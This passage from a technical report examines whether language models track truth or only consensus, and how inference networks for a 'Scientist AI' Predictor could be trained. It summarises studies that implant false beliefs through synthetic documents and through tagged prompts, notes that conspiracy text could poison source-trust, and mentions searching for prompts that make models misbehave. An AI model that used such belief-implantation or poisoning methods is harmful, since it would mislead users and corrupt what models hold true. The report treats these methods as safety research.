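The network memorises the attribute that occurs most often with a subject, and Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that "truth" in their experiment means only this. In this report's terms, they found a variable for agreement with the majority of the training text.

In their world, the most common attribute in the texts about a subject is always the right one, because the errors are random. Even if only 30% of the texts were true, the right attribute would appear in 30% of the texts about its subject and each wrong one in about 0.14%.

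People's errors are less random. Suppose each subject has one fixed wrong attribute that all false texts use, as in a community with its own doctrine. Distinguishing the two kinds of text still saves the network H(ρ) bits, but only how often each occurs now distinguishes the truth from the doctrine. If half the texts follow the doctrine, the two are interchangeable, and if 70% do, the network would presumably encode the doctrine as true. This is the label swap again, and it agrees with Krestnikov's finding that models favoured correct answers over random errors but generally not over a consistent false rule.

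Ravfogel and colleagues checked whether errors cluster in real text, using 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled the events. Of the events with a definite label, 2.09% were false. If the labels were independent, two events from one article would both be false 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An article that correctly reports that a strike did not take place therefore contains a "false" event. The result shows that denials cluster within articles, but errors may not. The effect is also small. Learning that one event in an article is false raises the probability that another is false from 2.1% to 4.3%. On average, knowing one event's label reduces uncertainty about another's by about 0.0003 bits, although a long article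 contains many such clues.

### The same pattern in pretrained models

The researchers next trained small but otherwise ordinary transformers on pairs of English sentences, either both true or both false. The two phases appeared again. They then tested Llama 3 8B, a pretrained model, on sentences about which languages people speak. The probability it assigned to the right answer in the next sentence was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the average difference between its internal states for true and false statements made the right answer more likely again.

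The drop makes sense for a text predictor, since a text with two errors will probably contain a third. A variable that tracked whether the claim itself is true should hardly change, because two errors about other people's languages are not evidence about this person's language. The model tracks something closer to the reliability of the passage, measured against what most text says.

Ravfogel and colleagues also followed Pythia-6.9B through training, using the intermediate versions its developers published. The table shows how well a probe predicted whether the preceding sentences were true, with a score of 0.5 being chance.

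| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe score | Extra entropy after false sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

The phases overlap in this model, perhaps because a real model's training keeps introducing new facts. The researchers found no sign that normalization produced the truth signal in this model, so large models probably compute it in some other way.

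### Tracking authors

The idea that language models keep track of who is writing came earlier. Andreas trained a network on an artificial encyclopedia in which some authors held one set of beliefs, some held another, and some held both. Of the articles the trained network generated, 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type, it produced that type's propositions 89% of the time.

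Andreas concludes that a model trained on text by authors with incompatible beliefs need not, as a whole, hold a belief about any proposition. The variable in his network represents the type of author.

Something similar happens with real text. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single neuron came to indicate whether a review was positive, and it predicted the ratings of film reviews with 92% accuracy. Networks can evidently form a variable that nobody labeled, in this case the reviewer's opinion, if it helps to predict the rest of a document.

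In 2024, Joshi and colleagues applied the idea to truthfulness. As Ravfogel and colleagues describe it, truthful authors share a style, such as the formal prose of Wikipedia, so a model can recognise a truthful "persona" from the wording and continue accordingly. Such a variable would measure how reliable a source is, so it would be wrong about a careful forger or a truthful author who writes casually. The four-token world has no stylistic clues, so its network must have learned to check the content, though only against other texts.

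### Learning which source to trust

A good world model should also learn how far to trust a source from that source's record. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether ordinary training produces this behaviour. They replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with random aliases and trained a version of Pythia with 2.8 billion weights in two stages.

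1. In the first stage, the model saw definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra" and, in separate documents, questions and answers about the aliases, such as what xyz did (queen). A random string of six characters, the tag, stood at the start of each definition. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other never did.
2. In the second stage, the model saw only definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. There were no questions, so nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently.

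Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag. The researchers describe the difference as small but significant, and it held across 20 runs with different random tags and aliases. The difference became noticeable in models with a billion weights or more.

This is the clearest evidence in this literature of a variable for source reliability, but the model used it badly. In one variation, the reliable tag was right for 95% of its definitions and the unreliable tag was wrong for 95%. The model absorbed the reliable tag's wrong definitions more than the unreliable tag's right ones, even though the answers in its training data showed which definitions were right. A sound system would let direct evidence about an alias override the source's overall record, so trusting the favoured source regardless is a partial form of copying.

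Reliability in this experiment also means agreement with the rest of the training text. If the questions and answers had contained popular misconceptions, the model would have learned to trust the source that repeated them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could poison a model in this way.

Two further results suggest that the model did not store the source's reliability alongside each claim. With the standard word order, a probe could not recover from the model's internal activity which tag an alias's definition had carried. The tag seems to have affected how much the model learned from a definition during training. If so, the model, unlike a Bayesian system, could not easily discount what it had learned from a source that later turned out to be fraudulent. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did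 better on definitions with a third, unfamiliar tag than on those with the reliable tag. They could not explain this, and definitions with the reliable tag did better when they merged the two stages.

The researchers repeated the main result with GPT-Neo, Llama 2 and T5, with questions about films and books, and with an image network trained on handwritten digits. A small transformer trained from scratch on lists of numbers showed a weak version of the effect, so the effect doesn't depend on what a model learned from the web. The effect shrank as the batch size grew and disappeared when each update used nearly the whole data set, though overall performance fell too. It appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition.

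### Facts that researchers implant

A later experiment found that sources mattered much less. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents that all assumed the same false claim, for example that cakes are normally baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then rewrote the documents to attribute the claim to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody recognisable. The choice of source made no difference to how far the model accepted the claim. Clear statements of the claim and consistency between the documents mattered more.

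The two findings are compatible because the model could learn from the track record of Krasheninnikov's tags, whereas the sources in Slocum's documents only looked credible. Slocum's documents are closer to ordinary text, where most claims appear without a record of their source's past errors.

The 40,000 documents also all came from a single description of a fictional world. In the running example, the probability of a claim stays at 0.46 no matter how many copies of one source there are. The model had no direct information that the documents shared an origin, but their unusual agreement was evidence of it. That agreement instead made the model more likely to treat their claims as true.

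The implanted claims affected the model's behavior in other tasks. It used the wrong temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven, and it defended most of the claims through a four-turn debate with another model. More reasoning did not help. A second model, Qwen3-32B, wrote in its reasoning that 350°F is common advice but still chose 450°F. This is somewhat encouraging because it shows that the model represented what people commonly say separately from its own conclusion, although that conclusion came from 40,000 false documents.

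Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues also applied a standard truth probe to the models' internal activations. It classed most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. It gave much the same result for a model that had only been prompted to accept the claim, although such models often abandoned the claim when challenged. The probe therefore doesn't distinguish a settled belief from one that the model adopts for a conversation.

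A stricter probe searched for any direction in the model's internal activity that separates the implanted falsehoods from true statements. It still detected most of the falsehoods, but it missed every claim about events after the model's training data ended and three of five about somewhat earlier events, which were the most plausible claims. Part of the probe responded to how normal a statement was, which is closer to conventionality than to truth. Overall, these results show a variable that follows what a large, consistent body of training text asserts, unless what the model learned earlier strongly contradicts it.

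Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained one model to accept any claim placed inside a particular tag. Each training example contained a tagged claim followed by a document that treated the claim as true. Most of the claims were false, but the researchers included some true ones so that the tag would not signal falsehood. They then put new false claims in the tag and measured how often the model acted on them without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, the original model did so 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

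The researchers also translated the model's internal activity into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms appeared often when the original model processed a false claim, but in the trained model they appeared no more often for false claims in the tag than for true ones. The trained model retained most of its earlier knowledge and could still tell real places from fictional ones. However, it often gave up the new claims when a user pushed back.

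This supports the worry that a network might treat anything in factual syntax as true. Training on documents covering a hundred claims was enough to make the model act on most new claims in the tag. Sutradhar and Roger's training rewarded the model for treating tagged claims as true, because every document agreed with its tag, whereas Scientist AI's training data would also need false statements in factual syntax.

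### Questions about beliefs and questions about facts

In 2025, Suzgun and colleagues reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that models tested on KaBLE, the benchmark from *Belief in the Machine*, often fail to acknowledge that a user holds a belief when that belief is false.

*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tested ten open-weight models by telling each one "I believe that X" and then asking "Do I believe that X?" The right answer was always yes, but the models did 28 percentage points better when X was true than when it was false. With "I vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points. With "I seriously doubt", the models did 14 points better when X was false.

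The models often checked whether the claim was true instead of answering the question. When their written reasoning included such a check, they answered questions about false beliefs correctly 25% of the time, compared with 76% when it did not. Their accuracy on false claims, averaged over four verbs such as "believe" and "think", was 48%. It rose to 81% when they were told not to check facts and fell to 37% when they were told to check them.

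So these models can answer both questions, but they often answer the wrong one. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers partly separated the two by weakening the model's attention to the words of the claim. Its accuracy in confirming that someone holds a false belief rose from 59% to 71%, while its accuracy in recognising the same kind of claim as false fell only from 83% to 80%. The other nine models showed smaller, mixed or no effects.

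This is evidence that a network can distinguish the content of an assertion from the fact that somebody made it, which a Predictor would also have to do. It doesn't show what the network checks the claim against, because KaBLE's claims are clear-cut and a model that compared them with general opinion would behave the same way. *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) also finds that models reported facts better than beliefs when given short stories and a choice between "know", "believe" and "doubt".

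The wording of an assertion also affects whether a model accepts it. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, worded each of 3,458 false claims, such as that London is the capital of France, in 19 ways, which gave 65,702 expressions of belief. They presented these to 18 models with 1 to 30 billion weights. They counted a model as persuaded if it then affirmed the false claim and denied the true one, and they left out facts the model had not already known.

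Appeals to authority ("According to Wikipedia") were among the most persuasive forms, while hedged claims and reports of what someone else believes were among the least. A system that weighed testimony should behave roughly this way. But commands ("Don't forget that the capital of France is London") and emotional appeals were also unusually persuasive. A way of speaking is good evidence only if people use it more often for true claims than for false ones, which seems unlikely for "Just accept the goddamn truth". The models seem to use a rough measure of source reliability that also increases with insistence.

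Larger Llama and Gemma models were harder to persuade than smaller ones, and most models became harder to persuade after training to follow instructions. Qwen3 models were easy to persuade at every size. Because all the claims were false, the results don't show whether the resistant models were better at using evidence or just unresponsive to what they were told. A test with true claims that the models had not learned in training could distinguish these explanations.

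### How far the results carry over

None of these experiments gave a network a named truth variable, trained it on contextualized text, or used the exact posterior as its target, so the failures don't show that Scientist AI would fail. Slocum's model learned from documents that stated falsehoods as facts, whereas a Predictor would learn from records that a particular document had stated them. It could predict these records without accepting the claims, though it might accept them anyway.

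The successes don't carry over completely to a Predictor either. Ravfogel's network could check each statement against an answer it had memorised from thousands of texts. For an unsettled question in medicine or politics, the data may contain no such answer, or the most frequent answer may be wrong. The network also learned only one kind of relation between subjects and attributes, whereas a Predictor would need a truth variable with the same meaning in every field.

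The order of learning probably matters for Scientist AI. For several thousand steps, the network with four-token texts had learned the facts but did not use truth. Anyone who tested it then would have concluded that it was not going to, but with more training it did. A developer who finds an unused truth variable should therefore keep training for a while before changing the design.

A small change to the four-token world could test for consensus substitution. For 50 of the 512 subjects, most texts would give the same wrong attribute. Every training text would be marked as a statement or a measurement, and the measurements would always give the right attribute. Each of the 50 subjects would need at least two measurements, because a single one would not train a network to separate truth from opinion. A linear classifier trained to recognise true texts about the other 462 subjects would then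 be applied to unmarked texts about the 50. The network has learned general opinion if the classifier labels the popular attribute as true, and something closer to the truth if it labels the measured one as true.

Ravfogel's models each took at most half an hour to train on old graphics cards, so a researcher could repeat the experiment with different numbers of measurements to find out how many are needed.

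## Training the inference network on the model's own posterior or on observed text

The networks in the previous section learned from text, and researchers then looked inside them for a truth variable. An inference network has to output that variable directly. Text alone doesn't contain the right output, so the training signal has to come from the world model.

Training usually reduces the KL divergence between a target distribution P and the network's distribution Q, and this can run in two directions:

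forward: KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P log(P/Q)
reverse: KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q log(Q/P)

The forward divergence is infinite if Q gives zero probability to something that can happen under P. The reverse divergence averages over what Q produces, so leaving a possibility out of Q has little effect on it.

### Four training signals

A text predictor minimizes −log Q(a) for each recorded assertion or silence a. Averaged over the data, this loss is the forward divergence KL(text ‖ Q) plus a constant. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this direction mass-covering, because the model must give some probability to every text that occurs, true or false. In the running example, the source asserts 520 of 1,000 claims like x, so the loss is lowest when the network gives assertion a probability of 0.52. A network that output the posterior, 0.46, would have a slightly higher loss (1.009 bits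 per claim instead of 0.999), so this training pushes it away from the posterior.

The variational bound depends on the world model. If that model stays fixed, maximizing the bound on real text minimizes the reverse divergence KL(Q(t | a) ‖ P(t | a)).

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed a different signal in 1995 with the wake-sleep algorithm, which alternates between two phases. In the wake phase, the network guesses the latent variables behind real data, and the world model learns from those guesses. In the sleep phase, the world model generates its own data, which *Reweighted Wake-Sleep* (2014) calls "dream" samples, and the network learns to recover the latent variables behind them. For truth and assertion, the sleep phase has three steps:

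1. The world model draws a truth value t, which is "true" with probability 0.30.
2. It draws an assertion or silence a, using the rate 0.8 if t is true and 0.4 if t is false.
3. The network sees only a, and training adjusts its weights to lower −log Q(t | a).

About 520 of 1,000 draws contain an assertion of the claim. The claim is true in 240 of these and false in 280, so the best estimate of its probability is 240/520 = 0.46. Without an assertion, the best estimate is 60/480 = 0.125. Both estimates come from counting draws, without applying Bayes' rule. The same procedure works for 300 claims at once, because drawing truth values and then text is easy even when summing over all combinations of truth values is impossible.

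*A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) explains that the sleep phase minimizes the forward divergence, KL(P(t | a) ‖ Q(t | a)). The sleep phase therefore penalizes a network more and more as it approaches copying assertions, while the reverse divergence levels off. For example, if the probability the network assigns to an asserted claim rises from 0.999 to 0.999999, the forward divergence rises from 3.0 to 6.7 nats and the reverse divergence stays at 0.77.

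The fourth signal comes from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which Yoshua Bengio and others introduced in 2021 to find varied candidate molecules. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step and learns to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to a given score, the reward. The name comes from picturing probability as a fluid that enters at the start, divides at each step and arrives at each object in an amount equal to its reward. One common training loss is trajectory balance, which Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022), in *GFlowNets and variational inference*, write as

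(log [Z · P_F(τ) / (R(x) · P_B(τ | x))])².

Here τ is the route by which the network built object x, P_F is the probability that it takes this route, and R is the reward. P_B divides the reward among the routes that lead to the same object, and Z is a learned estimate of the total reward. If the network settles truth values in a fixed order, there is only one route to each result and P_B is 1. With the unnormalized posterior P(t, a) as the reward, the loss becomes

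(log [Z · Q(t | a) / P(t, a)])².

After an assertion, the rewards are 0.24 for "true" and 0.28 for "false". The loss is zero for both only if Z = 0.52 and Q = 0.24/0.52 = 0.46, so the network learns the probability of the assertion (Z) and the probability of the claim (Q) as two separate numbers.

Whitammer and colleagues proved that if the network trains on its own samples, the sampler's average gradient under the trajectory balance loss is twice that under the reverse divergence. Unlike the variational bound, trajectory balance can also use samples from other sources without reweighting them.

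| Training signal | Divergence it reduces | Learned after one assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Observed text | Forward, from text to network | No truth value, only the 0.52 chance of an assertion |
| Variational bound, world model fixed | Reverse, from network to posterior | 0.46 |
| Sleep phase | Forward, from posterior to network | 0.46 |
| Trajectory balance on the network's own samples | Reverse, from network to posterior | 0.46 |

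### The network inherits the world model's mistakes

The answer 0.46 is right because the world model had the right numbers. The next table shows what the network would learn from perfect sleep-phase training under other world models, which all give the source's assertion the same probability. Each triple lists the prior and the two rates.

| World model | Chance of an assertion | Network's answer after an assertion | After none |
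|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.30, 0.8, 0.4) | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.125 |
| Swapped (0.70, 0.4, 0.8) | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.875 |
| Assertion equals truth (0.52, 1, 0) | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Truth has no effect (0.30, 0.52, 0.52) | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| "True" means "in the textbooks" (0.30, 0.8, 0.4) | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.125 |

If the world model equates truth with assertion, every asserted claim it generates is also true, so the inference network can copy assertions as its answers about truth without making errors. The sleep-phase loss then reaches zero. With the original world model, the loss can't fall below 0.78 bits per claim, because an assertion leaves doubt about whether the claim is true. A developer who chose between world models by how well the inference network recovers their latent variables would therefore choose the one that equates truth with assertion.

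The network gives the same answers in the last row as in the first, but in the last row they are probabilities that a claim is in the textbooks. Training the inference network can pass on a distinction between truth and assertion that the world model already makes, but it can't create one. This limit applies to both trajectory balance and the variational bound, since both take their target from the world model. Disagreement between sources can refute the copying model, but only training the world model itself uses that evidence.

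### Sampling from a language model's posterior

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, applied GFlowNets to language models. A language model can easily score a whole text made of a beginning X, a middle Z and an end Y. It can't easily sample a middle that fits both sides, because it writes from left to right. The researchers started with a copy of the language model and fine-tuned it to sample Z with the reward

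R(Z) = P(XZY),

the original model's probability for the whole text. This is the posterior of Z up to a constant. Depending on the task, Z was a missing sentence, a reason or a series of calculation steps.

In the first test, the model had to generate random whole numbers from 0 to 100. The KL divergence from a uniform distribution was 3.37 for the original model, GPT-J with 6 billion weights, and 0.0000975 after GFlowNet fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm for maximizing reward, removed most invalid answers but left the valid ones badly skewed, because every valid number earned the same reward.

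The next table compares the method with ordinary fine-tuning on examples and, where the researchers tried it, with PPO. In the story task, the model filled in the fourth of five sentences, and the score measures similarity to the original. In the review task, the model said whether a film review states facts or opinions. In the arithmetic task, the model had trained only on problems with three or four numbers and could use a calculator that handles two numbers at a time.

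| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | PPO | GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing story sentence | 0.094 | – | 0.184 |
| Film reviews, 10 labelled examples | 64.3% | – | 71.4% |
| Film reviews, 20 examples | 69.1% | – | 81.1% |
| Film reviews, 50 examples | 89.7% | – | 87.7% |
| Arithmetic, 3 numbers | 72.1% | 30.6% | 95.2% |
| Arithmetic, 4 numbers | 19.6% | 13.7% | 75.4% |
| Arithmetic, 5 numbers | 12.8% | 5.6% | 40.7% |

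These gains are large for so little data, although ordinary fine-tuning caught up on the reviews once it had 50 examples. Only the random-number test measures how close the sampler came to its target; the others measure whether its samples were useful. The arithmetic and review tasks also supplied correct answers as Y, whereas for most claims about the world, Y would be what people said.

The main limitation, which Hu, Jain and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method "improves inference but not the knowledge in the LM", so it doesn't address hallucination or miscalibration. Suppose a language model had trained only on text from before 1982, and its sampler had to fill the gap between "The doctor found a peptic ulcer" and "A month later he was well." A perfect sampler would mostly write that the patient rested and avoided stress. It would rarely mention antibiotics, because it would match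 the low probability the language model assigned to them.

### Larger models since 2025

Researchers have since applied this approach to other tasks. *GFlowPO* (2026) lists mathematical reasoning, puzzles and the search for prompts that make a model misbehave as applications, and *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (2025) uses it to infer the hidden reasoning behind answers about images.

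*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used trajectory balance to train models with 7 and 32 billion weights. The method beat two standard reinforcement learning algorithms on mathematics benchmarks, PPO by 5.1% and GRPO by 10.0% on average, and produced more varied solutions. The training target is the original model's distribution reweighted by a score for correct answers, so it isn't a posterior over what is true in general.

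FlowRL used a small extra network to estimate Z for each prompt. In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced that network's output with random noise, and average accuracy rose from 35.61% to 36.19%. They also found that FlowRL's gradients exploded in 55 of 421 training steps. Their method estimates Z from the samples that training already draws. Training was stable on models with up to 235 billion weights, and a 14-billion-weight model trained this way reached a rating of 2048 on the programming site Codeforces.

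GFlowNet training works at a much larger scale than Hu, Jain and colleagues tried. But if a method scores just as well when noise replaces a quantity its target depends on, task scores are weak evidence that it samples from the intended distribution. An inference network for truth would need to be compared directly with exact posteriors, at least on problems small enough to calculate them.

### Missed modes

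A posterior may have several modes, or regions of high probability, such as one in which an agency's reports are honest and another in which they are all wrong. A sampler that trains only on its own output can miss one of these modes.

In the running example, suppose that the network has come to answer "true" every time the source asserts x. All its samples then have reward 0.24. If Z is also 0.24, the loss on every sample is

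(log [0.24 × 1 / 0.24])² = 0.

The network never samples "false", so it never incurs the loss that would correct it. Copying also incurs no loss when the source stays silent, with Z = 0.42. The two values of Z show the mistake. They should be the probabilities of assertion and silence and add up to 1, but 0.24 and 0.42 add up to 0.66. A developer could check for this by comparing Z with an ordinary text predictor's probability for the same text. The check would need a reliable Z, which FlowRL's extra network evidently didn't provide. The estimate in GFlowRL would not help either, because averaging over the copying network's own samples also gives 0.24.

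The remedy is to train the network on answers to which it assigns low probability. If it gives "false" a probability of 0.001 and training includes "false" anyway, the loss is about 50 and the weights change. Hu, Jain and colleagues mixed samples from the current network with samples from a modified version of it and with stored samples from earlier. Whitammer and colleagues found samples not drawn from the current network especially useful for targets with many modes.

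With hundreds of claims, though, random exploration will rarely find the right alternative combination. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) shows that a GFlowNet with random exploration can keep sampling a region it already fits well and misrepresent others. Wang, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training*, report that language models fine-tuned with GFlowNet training remain prone to mode collapse, in which too many samples share an opening and sample lengths are biased. They attribute this to a weak training signal for early choices and an unrepresentative store of past samples. Their method addresses both problems and improved the diversity of molecules generated by language models.

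A theorem in Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, gives the general condition. The forward and reverse divergences together are at most

c · √(2 · coverage ratio · average loss),

where c is at most 2 for trajectory balance. The coverage ratio is large when training rarely visits the places where the sampler and its target differ. It is infinite if training never visits one of them, and the bound then guarantees nothing, even with zero loss.

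Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is for FlowRL. Zhu and colleagues present FlowRL as a way to cover all the good solutions. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) objects that it still minimizes the reverse divergence and therefore tends to settle on a few modes. These views don't conflict if training reaches a divergence of zero, because the forward and reverse divergences are both zero only when the network's distribution equals the target. When the network can't represent the target, the two divergences have different minima.

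Suppose it is uncertain whether an agency is reliable, so that two of its claims are both true with probability 0.49, both false with probability 0.49, and split with probability 0.01 each way. The correct probability for either claim is 0.50. If the network gives each claim a separate probability, as if the two were independent, minimizing the forward divergence gives 0.50 for both. Minimizing the reverse divergence produces near certainty, with both claims at about 0.98 or both at about 0.02, depending on where training starts.

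A sampler that conditions its answer to the second claim on its answer to the first can represent this posterior exactly. But *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that such a model can concentrate on one valid output much more easily than it can spread its probability correctly, which requires coordinating its choices at every branching point. A limited model therefore tends to concentrate on a few outputs when the reward is strong.

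The forward divergence would avoid this, but it needs samples from the target, which for a real text is the posterior that nobody can calculate. *On Divergence Measures for Training GFlowNets* (2024) makes the same point and uses reweighted samples from the network instead. The sleep phase avoids the problem by generating the text along with the truth values, so each truth value is automatically a correct posterior sample for its text. But the network then trains on generated text instead of real text.

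### Amortized and exact inference

The amortization gap remains even with the right objective, because the network uses one set of weights for every query. Suppose half the training claims come from the source in the running example and half from a much better one, which asserts 99% of true claims and 1% of false ones. The correct probability that an asserted claim is true is 0.46 for the first source and 0.98 for the second. A network too small to take account of the source would learn the pooled frequency, (0.24 + 0.297) / (0.52 + 0.304) = 0.65, for both. Its estimate would be too high for the poor source and too low for the good one, although the world model distinguishes the two. Cremer and colleagues found that a larger inference network reduced the total error mainly by shrinking the amortization gap.

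The network also has to handle text it wasn't trained on. *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference* (2022) points out that the sleep phase provides unlimited training data, but that training on this data is equivalent to training on real data only if the world model generates data exactly as the world does. If the world model never produces irony, for example, the network gets no training in recognizing it.

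Extra computation at query time can correct some of these errors. In importance weighting, the system draws truth values from the network and weights each draw by P(t, a)/Q(t | a). Suppose the world model is right, but the network gives "true" a probability of 0.58 after an assertion, as in consensus substitution. The 58% of draws that are "true" each get weight 0.24/0.58 = 0.41, and the "false" draws each get 0.28/0.42 = 0.67. The weighted share of "true" is then 0.24/0.52 = 0.46, which is the correct probability. This fails for a network that copies the assertion, because it produces no "false" draws to reweight.

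Averaging over the Explainer's latent statements can't make this correction, because the Predictor itself assigns their probabilities. Drawing more statements reduces only the random error of the average.

### Training the two together

So far the world model has stayed fixed. In practice it has to be trained too, and wake-sleep trains it on the inference network's guesses.

With one source, wake-sleep preserves whatever answer the network starts with. Suppose the network starts by copying the source. In the wake phase, it labels the 520 asserted claims true and the other 480 false. The world model learns from these labels that 52% of claims are true and that the source asserts exactly those claims. In the sleep phase, the world model generates only pairs that fit this pattern, so the network keeps copying. If the network instead starts with 0.30 for every claim, the world model learns that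 truth has no effect on assertion, and training on its samples keeps the network at 0.30. The same happens with 0.46, because the world model's three numbers can fit any labels the network supplies. In every case, the world model predicts the source well.

Three independent sources remove most of these ties, but training can still be slow to stop the truth variable from copying a source. Suppose all three sources have the habits of the running example, but the truth variable follows one of them, and in the world model that source asserts only 0.1% of false claims. Each exact round of wake and sleep raises that figure by about 1.2% of its value, so it takes roughly 190 rounds to reach 1%, while the correct figure is 40%. If the figure starts at exactly zero, training never changes it.

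The two phases also minimize different divergences, so progress in one may not help the other. The thesis *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) notes that wake-sleep is not guaranteed to reach even a local maximum of the likelihood.

Hu, Jain and colleagues tried one round of such joint training on the film reviews. After training the sampler, they fine-tuned the language model on the reasons the sampler produced. Accuracy rose from 71.4% to 75.2% with 10 labelled examples and from 87.7% to 89.9% with 50, but fell from 81.1% to 78.7% with 20. A single round can't show whether the two models would drift over many rounds.

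Hu, Chen and colleagues proved that GFlowNet training converges even when the way of choosing samples changes during training, provided the changes are controlled. Halving the part of the error that training can remove takes four times as many steps. Another part may remain because the network's design prevents it from affecting the gradients. The proof assumes a fixed reward, so it doesn't apply when the world model is learning at the same time, because that changes the reward.

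### Requirement 3.34

Bengio and colleagues leave the choice among these methods open. Their rule that the exact posterior Pₙ must be the unique minimum of the training objective J is Requirement 3.34:

J(Pₙ) = 0 and J(Q) > 0 for every Q other than Pₙ.

This would exclude several of the objectives above. Plain text prediction fails because two networks can predict the records equally well and give different answers to "x is true". Wake-sleep with one source fails because every starting answer is stable. Trajectory balance fails if the network trains only on its own samples, since copying then has no loss. Rewards for answers that people like fail whenever people prefer an answer that differs from the posterior's. If the posterior is right, all three forms of collapse have a positive loss under J, and the only answers left in the running example are 0.46 and 0.125. If the posterior reflects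 general opinion, training would instead push a network that tracked the truth toward that opinion.

One objective that meets the requirement is the average squared difference between Q and Pₙ, but nobody can calculate it without already knowing Pₙ. A usable J must have the same minimum and be computable from the data. The sleep phase would qualify if it could draw world models from the posterior given all the records, but drawing them is an intractable inference problem. Trajectory balance needs only an unnormalized score for each candidate world model, and it has the right minimum if training samples every possibility and the network is large enough. But the score includes the probability of the whole data set under that world model, so computing it requires summing over unobserved truth values. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2022 GFlowNet that samples causal graphs as an early implementation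 and list efficient approximation of the posterior as future work.

A unique minimum may also make little difference in practice. Another requirement makes J an average over queries, so every query needs some weight. If a query has a weight of one in a trillion, a network that copies on it has a larger J than the posterior does, but the difference is too small to affect training. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a minimum total weight for queries about safety, though they don't say how large it should be.

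A unique minimum also doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. Bengio and colleagues separately assume that, as training continues, the Predictor comes arbitrarily close to the posterior with probability approaching 1 on the queries the system receives in use. Liu and colleagues likewise prove what a zero-loss solution looks like for GFlowRL, but not that training finds one.

Bengio and colleagues suggest a safety margin for a Predictor that has not converged. If its estimates are within 3 percentage points of the posterior, a guardrail meant to block every action with more than a 5% risk of harm should allow only actions with an estimated risk below 2%. Setting the margin requires knowing the size of the error, and they leave developing an estimator for it to later work.

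## Logical consistency as pressure toward a distinct truth variable

Nobody can calculate the exact posterior for a large body of text, but we know in advance that its probabilities obey the rules of logic. If x has a probability of 0.30, "not x" has a probability of 0.70. Assertions don't have to obey these rules, because people can contradict one another. A developer could therefore penalize a network for contradicting itself, which requires no labels, and hope that this separates its truth variable from what people say.

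### Constraints and penalties

Write q(x) for the network's probability that x is true. For any claims x and y, the rules are:

- Negation: q(x) + q(not x) = 1.
- Conjunction: q(x and y) is at most the smaller of q(x) and q(y), and at least q(x) + q(y) − 1.
- Entailment: if x entails y, then q(x) ≤ q(y).

If the source in the running example treats "not x" like any other claim, it asserts "not x" with probability 0.70 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.68. The assertion rates for x and "not x" then add up to 0.52 + 0.68 = 1.20. On a subject nobody writes about, they would add up to nearly zero.

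Assertion rates also violate the entailment rule, because people leave obvious consequences unsaid. "The bridge opened in 1931" entails "The bridge opened before 1950", but hardly anyone would write the second sentence.

A simple penalty adds up the squared violations. For negation and entailment, it is

[q(x) + q(not x) − 1]² + [max(0, q(x) − q(y))]².

Suppose x entails y, and people assert y with probability 0.10. A network that reports assertion rates as probabilities has a penalty of 0.20² + 0.42² ≈ 0.22. Several other answers have no penalty at all:

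| | x | not x | y | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion rates | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Right answer | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Assertion rates, adjusted | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Complete faith in x | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The third row shows the first two rates after the smallest change that makes them add up to 1. The result is consistent, but the probability of x is still too high.

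The penalty could be part of a Predictor's training objective but not all of it, because the posterior is not the penalty's only minimum. Bengio and colleagues want their objective to penalize inconsistent probabilities among the latent statements in an explanation, so that a plausible-looking argument that doesn't support its conclusion raises the loss.

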